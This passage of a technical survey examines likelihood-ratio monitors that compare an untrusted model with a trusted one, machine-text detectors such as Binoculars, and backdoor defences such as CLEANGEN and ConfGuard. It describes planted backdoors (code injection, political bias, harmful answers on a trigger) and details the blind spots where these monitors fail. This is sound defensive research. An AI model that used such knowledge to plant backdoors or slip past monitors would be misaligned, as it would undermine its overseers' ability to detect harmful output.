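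Part of this contrast comes from using the total likelihood, and perplexity would probably have done much better than 0.008. Length may also have helped the ratio, since a small advantage for the fine-tuned model on each token adds up over a long post. But length cannot explain the paradox in general, because the paradox also appeared in the CIFAR-10 and SVHN comparison, where all the images are the same size.

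The perfect scores also mean less because the far tests are easy. An earlier method that measured distances between a small model's internal representations had already scored 1.000 on SST-2. On CLINC150, a better test, the ratio improved AUROC from 0.821 to 0.917. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of the unfamiliar requests, it still flagged 38 percent of the familiar ones, compared with 54 percent for likelihood alone. A method that could use the labels of the 150 request types reached an AUROC of 0.982. Moving to a 13-billion-parameter model made almost no difference.

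When the guess is wrong, as it was for spam, the ratio can do worse than plain likelihood. It did so on text messages, and the larger model lowered its score further, to 0.810. Zhang and colleagues explain that spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so their messages don't resemble the natural language that the base model represents. The constant proxy, which allows for any string, suited these messages better. When the researchers fine-tuned the second model on spam, the ratio rose to between 0.998 and 1.000 on all three collections. They could estimate both sides of the ideal ratio because they had examples of the bad text, which operators worried about an unknown form of sabotage don't have.

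### Which objections a ratio answers

Le Lan and Dinh object to using density to flag outliers, even with a perfect model, because density depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose a quantity x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout. If someone records x² instead, values near zero are squeezed together and the density there rises. The point x = 0.1 now has a density of 5 and x = 1 has a density of 0.5, although the underlying quantity has not changed. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of this kind can rank the points in any order, including one that makes every outlier look normal.

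A ratio of the two models' densities avoids this problem, because recording the data differently multiplies both densities at a given point by the same factor, which cancels. The proof doesn't carry over directly to text, which is made of separate tokens with probabilities rather than densities. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that how people split text into tokens and which wordings they count as distinct are similarly arbitrary. Two models with the same tokenizer at least share those choices.

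Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame the models instead. They argue that a perfect model of a collection of animal and vehicle photographs would give house numbers a probability of zero, because the collection would never include one. They show that a small error is enough to spoil detection. In their example, a million ordinary items are equally likely and 10,000 unusual ones never occur. A model that wrongly moves 1 percent of its probability to the unusual items gives each of them slightly more than it gives an ordinary item, yet its average log-likelihood on ordinary data falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 unusual items, an error of one part in 10,000 has the same effect, and the average falls only to −13.8156. Excellent perplexity on ordinary text therefore doesn't guarantee that a trusted model gives low probability to the texts that should be flagged.

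Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two sources are separate, since the slightest random noise in the pictures would make the sources overlap. Overlap is the safer assumption for monitoring, because an honest model can produce a harmful text by mistake. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no test can be perfect when the sources overlap. They also show that a worse model can sometimes be the better detector, so improving T's perplexity won't necessarily improve detection. They treated one Glow model as the true source of ordinary images and trained a second, imperfect one on its output. In detecting photographs of celebrities, the true source scored 0.96 and the imperfect copy 0.98.

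Their most general result also applies to ratios. For essentially any score, even one based on perfect knowledge of the ordinary data, there is some unusual source that it detects no better than chance. For example, if a thousand texts are equally likely under the ordinary source, an unusual source could produce just one of them every time, and each output would get a normal likelihood. When two models err in the same way, taking a ratio cancels some of the error, but the ratio is optimal only when the alternative is the right one, and the method doesn't specify which alternative to choose.

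### Tests since 2025

The paradox persists in newer models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that the Diffusion Transformer, a type of image generator, can fail "catastrophically" at out-of-distribution detection. The paper also makes the same point about ratios, that knowing p(x) doesn't help determine whether x is more likely to come from a different distribution.

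*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) still finds the paradox in normalizing flows, the family that includes Glow. Kim's remedy compares each input with stored examples of ordinary data and adds more noise to inputs that match poorly, which lowers their likelihood. This restored the expected ranking even when the model received only meaningless noise in place of the image, so in that case the useful information must have come from the comparison with the stored examples.

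Other researchers have stopped relying on a single likelihood figure. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises ratios and the other repairs for reducing everything a model computes to one or a few numbers. Its method uses the likelihoods from many points inside the model and judges batches of inputs instead of single ones. For text, in *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) use a language model's internal representation of each token. At a threshold that catches 95 percent of unusual inputs, their method cut the false positive rate from 27.84 to 4.67 percent on a news summarisation task. On English–French translation the rate fell only from 77.08 to 70.37 percent, so recognising unusual text is still far from solved.

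### Judging text that the model wrote itself

In nearly all of these experiments, the detector had to notice that the unusual data, such as photographs of house numbers or film reviews, came from a different source than the normal data. In monitoring, U writes every text, good or bad. Its output is usually fluent and likely under its own distribution, and a harmful answer can have the same topic, length and style as a harmless one. Differences in length and subject, which may account for much of the success on 20 Newsgroups, would therefore be little help.

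One experiment by Zhang and colleagues did score a model's own writing. They used MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems, to try to recognise questions on other subjects. When they applied the ratio to the questions alone, it often rated those questions as more ordinary than the maths problems. Its AUROC, with school arithmetic problems as the ordinary data, was 0.112 for reading-comprehension questions and 0.054 for yes/no questions, but 0.976 for questions about everyday physical tasks. They thought many of the questions were too short and uninformative to judge.

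They then had MetaMath answer each question and computed the ratio for the answer, given the question. This gave 0.688, 0.716 and 0.994 for the same three sets. The ratio now differed in the expected direction for all three, but catching 95 percent of the reading-comprehension questions required flagging 97 percent of the arithmetic problems.

When MetaMath gave a sensible reply to a general question, the ratio flagged it, because Llama assigned an ordinary reply a higher likelihood than MetaMath did. The flag was correct for the purpose, since the question was off-topic, but nothing was wrong with the reply. A monitor that treated MetaMath as U and Llama as T would invert the ratio, so it would tend to give its highest scores to answers to mathematical problems, which MetaMath was trained to solve.

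## What has machine-text detection shown about comparing two models?

Several detectors use the probabilities that language models assign to a text to judge whether a person or a model wrote it. One of the best known, Binoculars, uses two models. These detectors have a different purpose from a monitor that flags suspicious output, but in both cases a text may be surprising for an innocent reason.

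### Why low perplexity is not enough

Text written by a language model tends to be predictable to other language models, while people more often choose unlikely words. *Unsupervised Detection of LLM-Generated Polish Text Using Perplexity Difference* (Wróbel, 2025) measured this with 14 models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Every model's perplexity was 19 to 48 percent higher on the human texts than on the machine texts.

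A detector that flags text with low perplexity as machine-written makes many mistakes, partly because it rarely has the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysics" are easy to predict in the reply if you have seen the request, but the combination is very odd if you haven't. The reply's log-perplexity under Falcon, an open model, was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine writing, so a perplexity detector would attribute it to a person. A detector can also mistake human writing for a machine's, since people write predictable text too, such as "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3".

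A monitor avoids the simplest form of this problem because T receives the same prompt as U. The problem returns if U has used information T doesn't have, such as private reasoning or a document too long for T to process.

To detect machine text, DetectGPT (Mitchell et al., 2023) used a second model to make small changes to a passage and measured how far the passage's log-likelihood fell. Machine text tends to lie near a peak of the likelihood, where most changes make it less probable. Its successor, Fast-DetectGPT, is faster because it needs no rewritten versions. It takes the text's log-likelihood, subtracts the value expected if a model had chosen the tokens, and divides by the standard deviation (*Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, 2026).

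### How Binoculars works

Binoculars also compares a text's surprise with an expected value, but it gets that value from two models, the observer and the performer. Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B as the observer and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, as the performer.

Let Oᵢ(v) and Pᵢ(v) be the probabilities that the observer and the performer give to token v at position i, and let xᵢ be the token that actually appears there. For a text of n tokens, the detector first computes the performer's log-perplexity:

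log PPL = −(1/n) × Σᵢ log Pᵢ(xᵢ)

It then computes the log of the cross-perplexity:

log X-PPL = −(1/n) × Σᵢ Σᵥ Oᵢ(v) × log Pᵢ(v)

The inner sum covers the whole vocabulary. It weights the performer's surprise at each possible token by the observer's probability for that token, which gives the performer's expected surprise if the observer had picked the next token. The score is the quotient of the two quantities:

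B = log PPL / log X-PPL

(In the paper's general formula, the observer computes the log-perplexity, but in the experiments the performer does, as here.) Human texts score about 1 on average. Binoculars classifies a text as machine-written if its score is below 0.901, the threshold that Hans and colleagues chose to maximize accuracy on a set of reference texts.

Two invented examples show how the division helps. In the first, a person writes "She watched the stars through a window". For the last word, the performer gives "telescope" a probability of 0.8 and "window" 0.2, while the observer gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The performer's surprise at "window" is −log 0.2, or 1.61. Its expected surprise, weighted by the observer's probabilities, is 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 1.61, or 0.36.

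In the second, a model writes "The capybara's favourite subject was astrophysics". The performer gives "astrophysics" 0.2 and eight other subjects 0.1 each, and the observer gives "astrophysics" 0.36 and the others 0.08 each.

| Last word | Writer | Surprise | Expected surprise | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| window | person | 1.61 | 0.36 | 4.4 |
| astrophysics | model | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.78 |

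The performer gave both words a probability of 0.2, so their perplexity is the same. The quotient distinguishes them because "window" was a surprising choice at a predictable point, while "astrophysics" was the most likely choice at an unpredictable one. Scores for real texts are much closer to 1, since the detector averages over the whole text before dividing. GPT-4's capybara reply scored 0.73, which implies an expected log-perplexity of about 3.0, and Binoculars correctly identified it as machine text.

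Unlike the likelihood ratio P_U / P_T, this score uses only the performer's probability for the token that appeared. The observer is used to estimate how much surprise would have been normal. Hans and colleagues also found that the method works best when the two models are very close in performance, whereas a monitor usually pairs a strong U with a weaker T.

### Results on the models of 2023

Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on stories, news articles and student essays, half of them by people and half by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They argued that AUROC is a poor guide here because accusing a human writer does the most harm, so they reported how much machine text the detector caught at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. With the Falcon models, the results were:

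| Texts | Perplexity alone | Cross-perplexity alone | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| stories | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| news | 65% | 4% | 95% |
| student essays | 78% | 25% | 98% |

Perplexity alone had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all three collections, so the benefit of the second model appeared only at a strict threshold. The false positive rate of 0.01 percent is uncertain because the news collection contained only 2,500 human articles. That rate corresponds to 0.25 false positives in the collection, so the threshold had to be one that flagged none of the human articles, and the rate on new articles could be several times higher.

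Unusual human writing is a good test of whether the correction works. Hans and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48 to 76 percent of English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. On essays from a website for learners of English, Binoculars was right 99.67 percent of the time, and correcting the grammar did not change its accuracy. Random strings of tokens, which have very high perplexity, scored about 1.35, so Binoculars classified them as human.

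Famous texts were harder to classify, because they appear so often in training data that models can nearly reproduce them. Of 11 such texts, Binoculars misclassified three as machine-written: the US Constitution (score 0.76), Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech (0.81), and a passage from the series *Cosmos* (0.85). Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" had a log-perplexity of only 1.12, against 3.30 for one of his unreleased songs. Binoculars still narrowly classified the famous song as human-written, because its expected surprise was also low.

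Hans and colleagues consider the mistakes consistent with the score's purpose, since a model could well have produced the Constitution. But a monitor can miss a dangerous passage that both U and T have memorised, because T will assign it a high likelihood when U outputs it.

Binoculars also detected text from models unrelated to Falcon, which is useful when the model that wrote a text is unknown. It caught 92 percent of the GPT-3 texts and 90 percent of the GPT-4 texts in a large public collection. But it caught only 42 percent of a small sample of 129 texts that Hans and colleagues generated with GPT-4 in March 2024, compared with 97 percent of the texts from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro.

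### Is a weak scorer good enough?

The monitor relies on a weak model to score text from a stronger one. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2024) tested many such combinations in *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors*. They had language models, from small early ones to GPT-4, continue human-written stories and encyclopaedia passages from the first 20 tokens. They then measured how well 23 scoring models, with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, could distinguish the generated text from the originals.

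The small scorers did better overall. DetectGPT's test measures how sharply the likelihood falls when the text changes. With this test, OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, had an average AUROC of 0.92 across all the models that generated text. OPT-6.7B, a model from the same family about 50 times as large, averaged 0.54. On GPT-4's text, OPT-125M scored 0.90 and OPT-6.7B scored 0.71.

The advantage depends on the test and on the writer, however. These are the AUROCs of the same two scorers:

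| Scoring model | GPT-4's text, DetectGPT's test | GPT-4's text, log-likelihood | OPT-125M's text, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

With plain log-likelihood, the scorer's size made no difference to detecting GPT-4 text. The large scorer failed on text from a much weaker model, assigning it a lower likelihood than human text. Mireshghallah and colleagues found this pattern throughout, with models assigning high likelihood to text from models of their own size or larger and lower likelihood to text from smaller ones. They suggest that a large or fully trained model fits its training data more closely and so assigns high likelihood to a narrower range of text. In support of this, the final version of each model they checked during training was a worse detector than an earlier one.

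This pattern favours a monitor, because its T is normally the smaller model. The result is also somewhat reassuring about the capability gap, since a tiny scorer did not give unusually low probabilities to a much stronger model's ordinary prose. But continuing a story makes little use of the abilities in which strong models most exceed weak ones, and T might still give a very low probability to the correct steps of a difficult proof.

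OPT-125M was a good detector because it gave high likelihood to nearly all fluent machine text. A monitor, however, needs T to give low likelihood to U's harmful text, and a T that gives high likelihood to anything fluent will often fail to do that.

### The decline on newer models

Binoculars needs no examples of the text it is looking for, which makes it a "zero-shot" detector. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a thesis at the University of Waterloo, tested whether it still works on models released after it. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts, it caught these shares of OpenAI models' output:

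| Writer | Released | Academic | News | Stories | AUROC, academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 62% | 41% | 99% | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0% | 1% | 40% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 0% | 9% | 27% | 0.93 |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 0% | 11% | 30% | 0.80 |

Detection also declined for Anthropic's models, but less completely. The share of academic text caught fell from 49 percent for Claude 3 Opus to 6 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share of stories caught fell from 94 to 81 percent.

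The academic results for GPT-4.1 show that a detector can have an AUROC of 0.93 and catch nothing. AUROC averages over all pairs of human and machine texts, but the threshold depends only on the 1 percent of human texts that look most like machine writing. If those few texts score lower than practically all the machine texts, a threshold that flags no other human texts catches almost no machine text, even though most human texts score higher than most machine texts. The same problem can occur in monitoring, where a small number of odd but harmless outputs can force the threshold to a level that harmful ones never reach.

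David suggests that newer models write more like people, and that GPT-3.5 was easy to catch partly because it resembled the Falcon models. The newer models' writing was still recognisable, since a classifier trained on one OpenAI model's writing caught at least 97 percent of that model's texts. But trained classifiers go out of date. One trained on GPT-3.5 caught only 22 percent of o4-mini's texts, and one trained on o4-mini caught 56 percent of GPT-3.5's.

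Changing the scoring models can improve detection. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars missed much of the machine text in Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian and Arabic, and suspected that models better at those languages would catch more. An entry in PolEval 2025, a competition in processing Polish, tried this by running Binoculars with Bielik, a family of Polish models. Przybyła, Strebeyko and Wróblewska (2025) report in *PolEval 2025 Task 1 Śmigiel* that the entry won the category for systems without labelled training data, with an accuracy of 79.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

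A classifier based on the Qwen3-8B model, which had learned from labelled examples, won overall with 92.5 percent. Its lead depended on familiar material:

| Test texts | Binoculars with Polish models | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| familiar writers and subjects | 83.8% | 97.4% |
| new subjects | 79.3% | 90.8% |
| new writing model | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| new writing model and new subjects | 71.3% | 60.9% |

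The conditions in the last row are the closest to those faced by a monitor for unknown misbehaviour, and there comparing two models did better than learning from examples. But 71 percent is a modest result, and over the whole test the Binoculars entry wrongly flagged 11 percent of the human texts.

Wróbel's entry came second in the same category with 75.7 percent. It divides each text's log-likelihood by the number of characters instead of tokens, so it may interest operators whose models have different tokenizers. It then subtracts one model's perplexity from the other's. On machine text, Google's Gemma-3-27B and the Polish model PLLuM-12B had average perplexities per character of 1.84 and 1.69, a difference of 0.15. On human text, the averages were 2.49 and 2.01, a difference of 0.48. The entry classified texts with a difference below 0.22 as machine text.

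Wróbel argues that subtracting the perplexities solves the capybara problem, since an odd subject raises both and the difference stays small. But the difference stays small only if both rise by about the same amount. If the subject doubled both perplexities, the difference would also double, from 0.15 to 0.30, and the detector would attribute the text to a person. Dividing the perplexities would avoid this, although in Wróbel's tests it was two to six percentage points less accurate than subtracting.

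Another way to update Binoculars is to make one of its models more like the suspected writer. *kNNProxy* (2026) does this without further training and reports an average AUROC of 0.990 over several writing models. A monitor's operator knows the model to imitate is U. But the closer T comes to U, the more of U's flaws T may share, and the ratio does not detect shared flaws.

### Thresholds do not travel well

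A detector's old threshold may be wrong for a new collection of texts, even when the detector still ranks them fairly well. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), Tang, Li and colleagues used a benchmark called GEN to set a threshold for Binoculars that should flag 5 percent of human texts. The same threshold flagged 6.6 percent of the human texts in HART, a benchmark of essays, news, stories and scientific writing, but 30 percent of those in *DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that also includes novels and marketing copy. The test used only the English part of *DetectRL-X*, so a change of language can't explain the difference.

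Sometimes even the direction of the score changes with the model that generated the text. On text from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, Falcon's log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.78. On text from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC was 0.03, meaning that Falcon nearly always assigned the machine text a lower likelihood than the human text. Changing the threshold would not fix this, and reversing the score would make it fail on the larger model's text.

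Replacing the writing model may cause more trouble for a monitor than for a text detector. A text detector's harmless cases are human texts, which a new language model doesn't alter, so an outdated threshold mainly lets more machine text through. A monitor's harmless cases are U's own outputs, so an update to U can change both the harmless and the harmful outputs, and the false positive rate may rise as well. An operator would therefore need to recheck the threshold after every update to U or T and whenever U takes on a new kind of task.

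### Expected surprise at each position

Tang and colleagues show how much depends on judging each token against what was expected at its position. Their detector uses a single model, Falcon-7B, but runs it twice. On the first run the model has all the preceding text, and on the second it has only the token immediately before. Let p be the model's distribution at some position on the first run and q its distribution on the second. For the token x that appears there, the detector computes

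log [p(x) / q(x)] − D(p‖q)

The first term is a log-likelihood ratio between a well-informed model and a poorly informed one. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the resting level of that ratio when p chooses the token. The detector adds up the results for all positions and divides by their expected spread. These are the AUROCs with and without the subtraction, compared with Binoculars:

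| Benchmark | Ratio without subtraction | Ratio with subtraction | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| DetectRL-X | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| HART | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 wrote some of the texts, so a scoring model from 2023 could still help detect text from much newer models. This is evidence against the idea that machine text has become too human to detect with an old model's probabilities. But at a 5 percent false positive rate, the detector caught only 37 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's texts, and deleting some characters from the DetectRL-X texts reduced the share it caught from 66 to 21 percent.

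The same formula seems well suited to a monitor, with U in place of p and T in place of q. The operator could then subtract the resting level of the ratio at every position, instead of one average measured on harmless output. Unfortunately, this would also remove much of the evidence of misbehaviour, as the disk-space example shows. U gave "backups" a probability of 0.8 and T gave it 0.004, a log ratio of 5.30. If all other words count as one alternative, the expected ratio under U is

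0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.004) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.996) ≈ 3.92

Only 1.38 of the 5.30 remains. If U had given "backups" a probability of 1, nothing would remain. The calculation compares U's output with U's own distribution, so a backdoor that reliably produces the same words would look normal.

A safer standard is T's expected surprise when the word is sampled from T itself. Suppose that T gave "logs" a probability of 0.6 and "files" 0.396. Its expected surprise would be about 0.70, but its surprise at "backups" is 5.52, nearly eight times as high. Where any of several hundred file names would do, a surprise of 5.52 would be ordinary and the monitor could ignore it. A second trusted model could also supply the standard, as the observer does in Binoculars. Either standard accounts for positions that are hard for any model to predict, but not for the capability gap.

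### Authorship is not harm

All these detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text. If U writes a recipe for soup and a recipe for poison, a perfect detector of machine text would flag both. None of the experiments compared harmful and harmless texts by the same model, so we can't use a 95 percent detection rate for machine-written news to estimate how many harmful outputs a monitor would catch.

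Even a small change in the question can change which detector is best. HART includes human drafts rewritten by a model, and model drafts that a person, another model or a software tool edited to sound more human. Tang and colleagues compared eight detectors on these texts together with unedited ones. Their detector had the highest AUROC, 0.89, at identifying whether a person or a model wrote the first draft, while Binoculars had 0.71. When the task was to identify whether the final wording was human or machine in style, Binoculars had the highest AUROC, 0.77, and their detector had the lowest, 0.66.

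## Can the ratio catch backdoored output?

In tests on small models, comparing token probabilities removes most backdoored output, as long as a clean model would hardly ever write the text the attacker wants (the payload). These tests resemble monitoring more than machine-text detection does, because the same model writes both the harmful and the harmless answers. They are also a favourable case for the method, because a reliable trigger makes the bad behaviour nearly certain and the ratio large. The most direct test is of CLEANGEN, the defence that treats a token as suspicious when the ratio P_U / P_T reaches 20.

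### How CLEANGEN replaces tokens

CLEANGEN checks U's text four tokens at a time. If every ratio is below 20, U continues. Otherwise, CLEANGEN discards the first token whose ratio reaches 20 and any tokens after it. T then generates one replacement token, and U continues from there.

In the disk-space example, the program replaces "backups" with T's choice, perhaps "logs". U then continues from "delete old logs". If U generates the payload again later, the program removes it only if T again gives it a much lower likelihood than U does.

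U's probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can reach 20 only if T gives the token a probability of 0.05 or less. CLEANGEN therefore never removes a token to which T gives a probability above 0.05, however high U's probability is.

Li and colleagues made their trusted model by fine-tuning a base model on 1,800 ordinary conversations and 200 examples of harmless behaviour. They describe it as less capable than the untrusted model, but their results at the default settings are identical to those they list for a trusted model built from Llama-13B. Their main trusted model therefore seems to have been larger than the models it checked, which all had 7 billion parameters. They also tried two trusted models with 7 billion parameters, but none smaller.

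The number of tokens per check affects how long generation takes. Checking each token separately requires one pass of T for every pass of U, and generation took 1.85 times as long on average. Checking 20 tokens at a time wastes work because a suspicious token near the start means discarding nearly all the rest, and generation took 1.93 times as long. Checking four at a time took 1.30 times as long, ranging from 1.19 to 1.50 across the attacks.

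### Five backdoors in small models

Li and colleagues tested CLEANGEN on five backdoors. The first made a model write negatively about Joe Biden, the second added a line printing "pwned!" to Python code, and the third inserted mentions of McDonald's into unrelated answers. For example, when the third model was asked what a polygon is, it ended its definition with the McDonald's logo. The last two made models answer harmful questions about robbery or theft when the conversation also concerned banking, either in a single message or over two turns.

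The table gives the share of test prompts on which each attack succeeded. Fine-tuning means retraining the backdoored model on the same 2,000 clean examples used to train T. Speculative decoding, which also uses two models, is a way to speed up generation.

| Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | Speculative decoding | CLEANGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative remarks about Biden | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
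| code injection | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0 |
| McDonald's | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| harmful answers, two turns | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| harmful answers, one message | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

The clean examples were much more useful for building a T than for repairing U. Fine-pruning, which removes some of the model's weights before retraining it, came closest to CLEANGEN, with attack success rates of 0.12 or less. But it lowered the models' scores on MT-bench, a ten-point test of how helpful a chatbot's answers are, by 0.9 to 2.3 points. CLEANGEN changed the scores by −0.04 to +0.12 points.

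The exact threshold and the choice of T both mattered little. At thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 50, no attack succeeded more than 4 percent of the time. Across four choices of base model for T, the highest success rate was 5 percent.

Li and colleagues also used backdoored models as T. In six pairings of models with different backdoors, the attacks on U succeeded at most 5 percent of the time. They left out pairings of models with the same backdoor, where the shared flaw would cancel out of the ratio.

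A single replacement can change an entire answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked in one sentence about debit cards for a joint account and how to steal a vehicle. The backdoored model began with "Yes" and answered both parts. With CLEANGEN, the answer began with "I'm sorry" and was a refusal throughout, so the harmless question about debit cards also went unanswered. U generated most of that refusal itself, since it could still refuse once the opening words had changed.

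### Why the number of flagged tokens is a poor alarm

On prompts without a trigger, CLEANGEN replaced fewer than 5 percent of tokens. It usually replaced a larger share when the trigger was present, which suggests an operator could count replacements and raise an alarm when there are many. But with the code-injection backdoor, CLEANGEN replaced a smaller share of tokens on triggered prompts than on untriggered ones, even though it stopped the attack every time.

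Li and colleagues explain that the planted line was only a small part of the generated code. That accounts for why the share of suspicious tokens did not rise, but for it to be lower than in the harmless answers, the rest of the code must also have contained a smaller share of them, perhaps because code is more predictable. The defence also keeps the count down, because replacing the first token of the payload can prevent the rest from appearing.

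An alarm that went off at any suspicious token would catch short payloads, but it would also raise frequent false alarms. If just 1 percent of harmless tokens reached the threshold, independently of one another, a harmless 300-token answer would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. These false alarms usually do little damage in CLEANGEN, because it replaces the flagged word with another plausible one. A monitor that stopped the answer or called a human each time would be unusable at that rate.

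The attacks still failed at a threshold of 50, so an operator could use a higher threshold to reduce false alarms. But the tests at that threshold measured attack success and answer quality, not the number of false alarms.

### Why speculative decoding gives almost no protection

Speculative decoding also uses one model to check another's tokens, but its purpose is to generate text faster. A small draft model writes several tokens, and the large model scores them all at once and keeps those that pass a test. In Li and colleagues' experiment, T was the draft model and the backdoored U checked its tokens.

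*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out the rule. Write T(v) and U(v) for the probabilities of a token v at the current position. If T proposes v, the program accepts it with probability

min(1, U(v) / T(v))

If the program rejects v, it draws a replacement from the tokens that U favours more than T does, in proportion to max(U(v) − T(v), 0). The total probability of writing v is then

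min(T(v), U(v)) + max(U(v) − T(v), 0) = U(v)

The output therefore has exactly the distribution that U would have produced alone, whatever the quality of T. In the disk-space example, suppose that T gives "logs" 0.6, "files" 0.396 and "backups" 0.004, while U gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8:

| Word | T proposes it | Proposed and accepted | Added after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logs | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
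| files | 0.396 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| backups | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.796 | 0.8 |

T rarely proposes "backups", but the program rejects most of T's other proposals and writes "backups" instead. CLEANGEN uses the same two models but gives T the final choice wherever they disagree strongly.

Some programs use an approximate version that draws a fresh token from U after a rejection. This version would still write "backups" 64 percent of the time.

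The rule's acceptance rate does measure disagreement between the models. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) gives the chance of accepting a token as one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Here the chance of acceptance is only 20.4 percent. An operator could record low acceptance rates as a warning, but speculative decoding itself follows U when the models disagree.

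The results also give an idea of how noisy the success rates are. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) explains that speculative decoding then keeps a proposed token only if it is U's first choice, and otherwise writes that first choice. The text should therefore be identical to U's, yet the measured success rate rose from 0.65 to 0.85 for the two-turn attack and fell from 0.20 to 0.08 for the McDonald's attack. Differences in software or settings are a likely cause. The fall from 0.77 to 0.03 with CLEANGEN is far too large to explain this way, but the McDonald's result is less certain.

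### A clean reference for the same task

Later results with CLEANGEN depend heavily on how well T matches the task. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, tested it against three other attacks on Llama 2, using a T they fine-tuned on clean data for the same task. The attacks succeeded on 90.0, 98.8 and 99.6 percent of triggered prompts without the defence and on none with it. The share of ordinary answers that closely matched a reference answer hardly changed, staying between 17.9 and 19.3 percent.

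This comparison is close to ideal because T represents what U would have been without the poisoned examples. The payload was also a single fixed reply, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the output closely resembled it. Liu and colleagues warn that the protection may fail if the clean model is missing or poorly matched, or if the operator can see only U's text.

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned CLEANGEN into a detector by comparing U's original answer with the answer after replacements and flagging the prompt if the two differed greatly in meaning. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, this detector caught 80 percent of the backdoored answers but wrongly flagged 54 percent of the clean ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that it flagged so many clean answers because T differed from U in size and fine-tuning data, so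 the two models gave very different probabilities even to clean answers.

The same detector did badly on one harmless-looking payload, a sentence inviting the reader to click a link for more information. In general chat, it caught between 6.5 and 26 percent of these answers, depending on the trigger. Because the detector compared meanings, it's impossible to tell whether the ratio failed to flag the link or the similarity score didn't reflect its removal.

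### Watching one model's confidence

ConfGuard, a method from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, does not use T. It flags an answer once U has assigned a probability above 0.99 to each of ten consecutive tokens.

The idea relies on repetition in training. Suppose an attacker poisons 10 percent of a 10,000-example dataset, giving every poisoned example the same answer, and the developer trains on the dataset three times. The model then sees the planted answer 3,000 times and each ordinary answer only three times. It memorises the planted answer so thoroughly that, once the answer begins, every next token is almost certain. Ordinary writing has more points where several continuations are reasonable, and each such point resets ConfGuard's count.

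These are the average results for five kinds of trigger in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, where the payload was a fixed command:

| Test questions | ConfGuard: caught | ConfGuard: false positives | CLEANGEN detector: caught | CLEANGEN detector: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social reasoning (SIQA) | 99% | 2% | 94% | 16% |
| general chat (UltraChat) | 99% | 5% | 71% | 2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 97% | 8% | 80% | 54% |

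ConfGuard was also much faster. It added 0.4 percent to the time per answer, whereas CLEANGEN took 2.42 times as long as having no defence and needed about 7 gigabytes of extra memory. Li and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 1.30 times for CLEANGEN, so their figure may not hold for other models and software.

Requiring the model to be confident in every token works better than averaging, because an average lets nine near-certain tokens make up for one uncertain token. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the perplexity of the ten tokens instead of checking each one, false positives rose from 2 percent to 5 percent on SIQA and from 5 percent to 11 percent on UltraChat.

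But a model can be confident for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. With another model, Qwen2.5, ConfGuard wrongly flagged 19 percent of clean CommonsenseQA answers on average, and 60 percent in the worst combination of trigger and payload. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 had been trained on those questions or similar ones. A second model could help, because if U has memorized a standard licence notice, T probably assigns it a high likelihood too, and the ratio stays near 1.

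ConfGuard also needs a long, fixed payload. A shorter one may never fill the window of ten tokens, and a backdoor that produces a different harmful answer each time gives the model no fixed text to memorise. Every payload in the table's comparison was a fixed string, which favours ConfGuard. CLEANGEN doesn't require repetition, and it also worked on harmful answers and political remarks whose wording varied.

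### Looking for the trigger in the prompt

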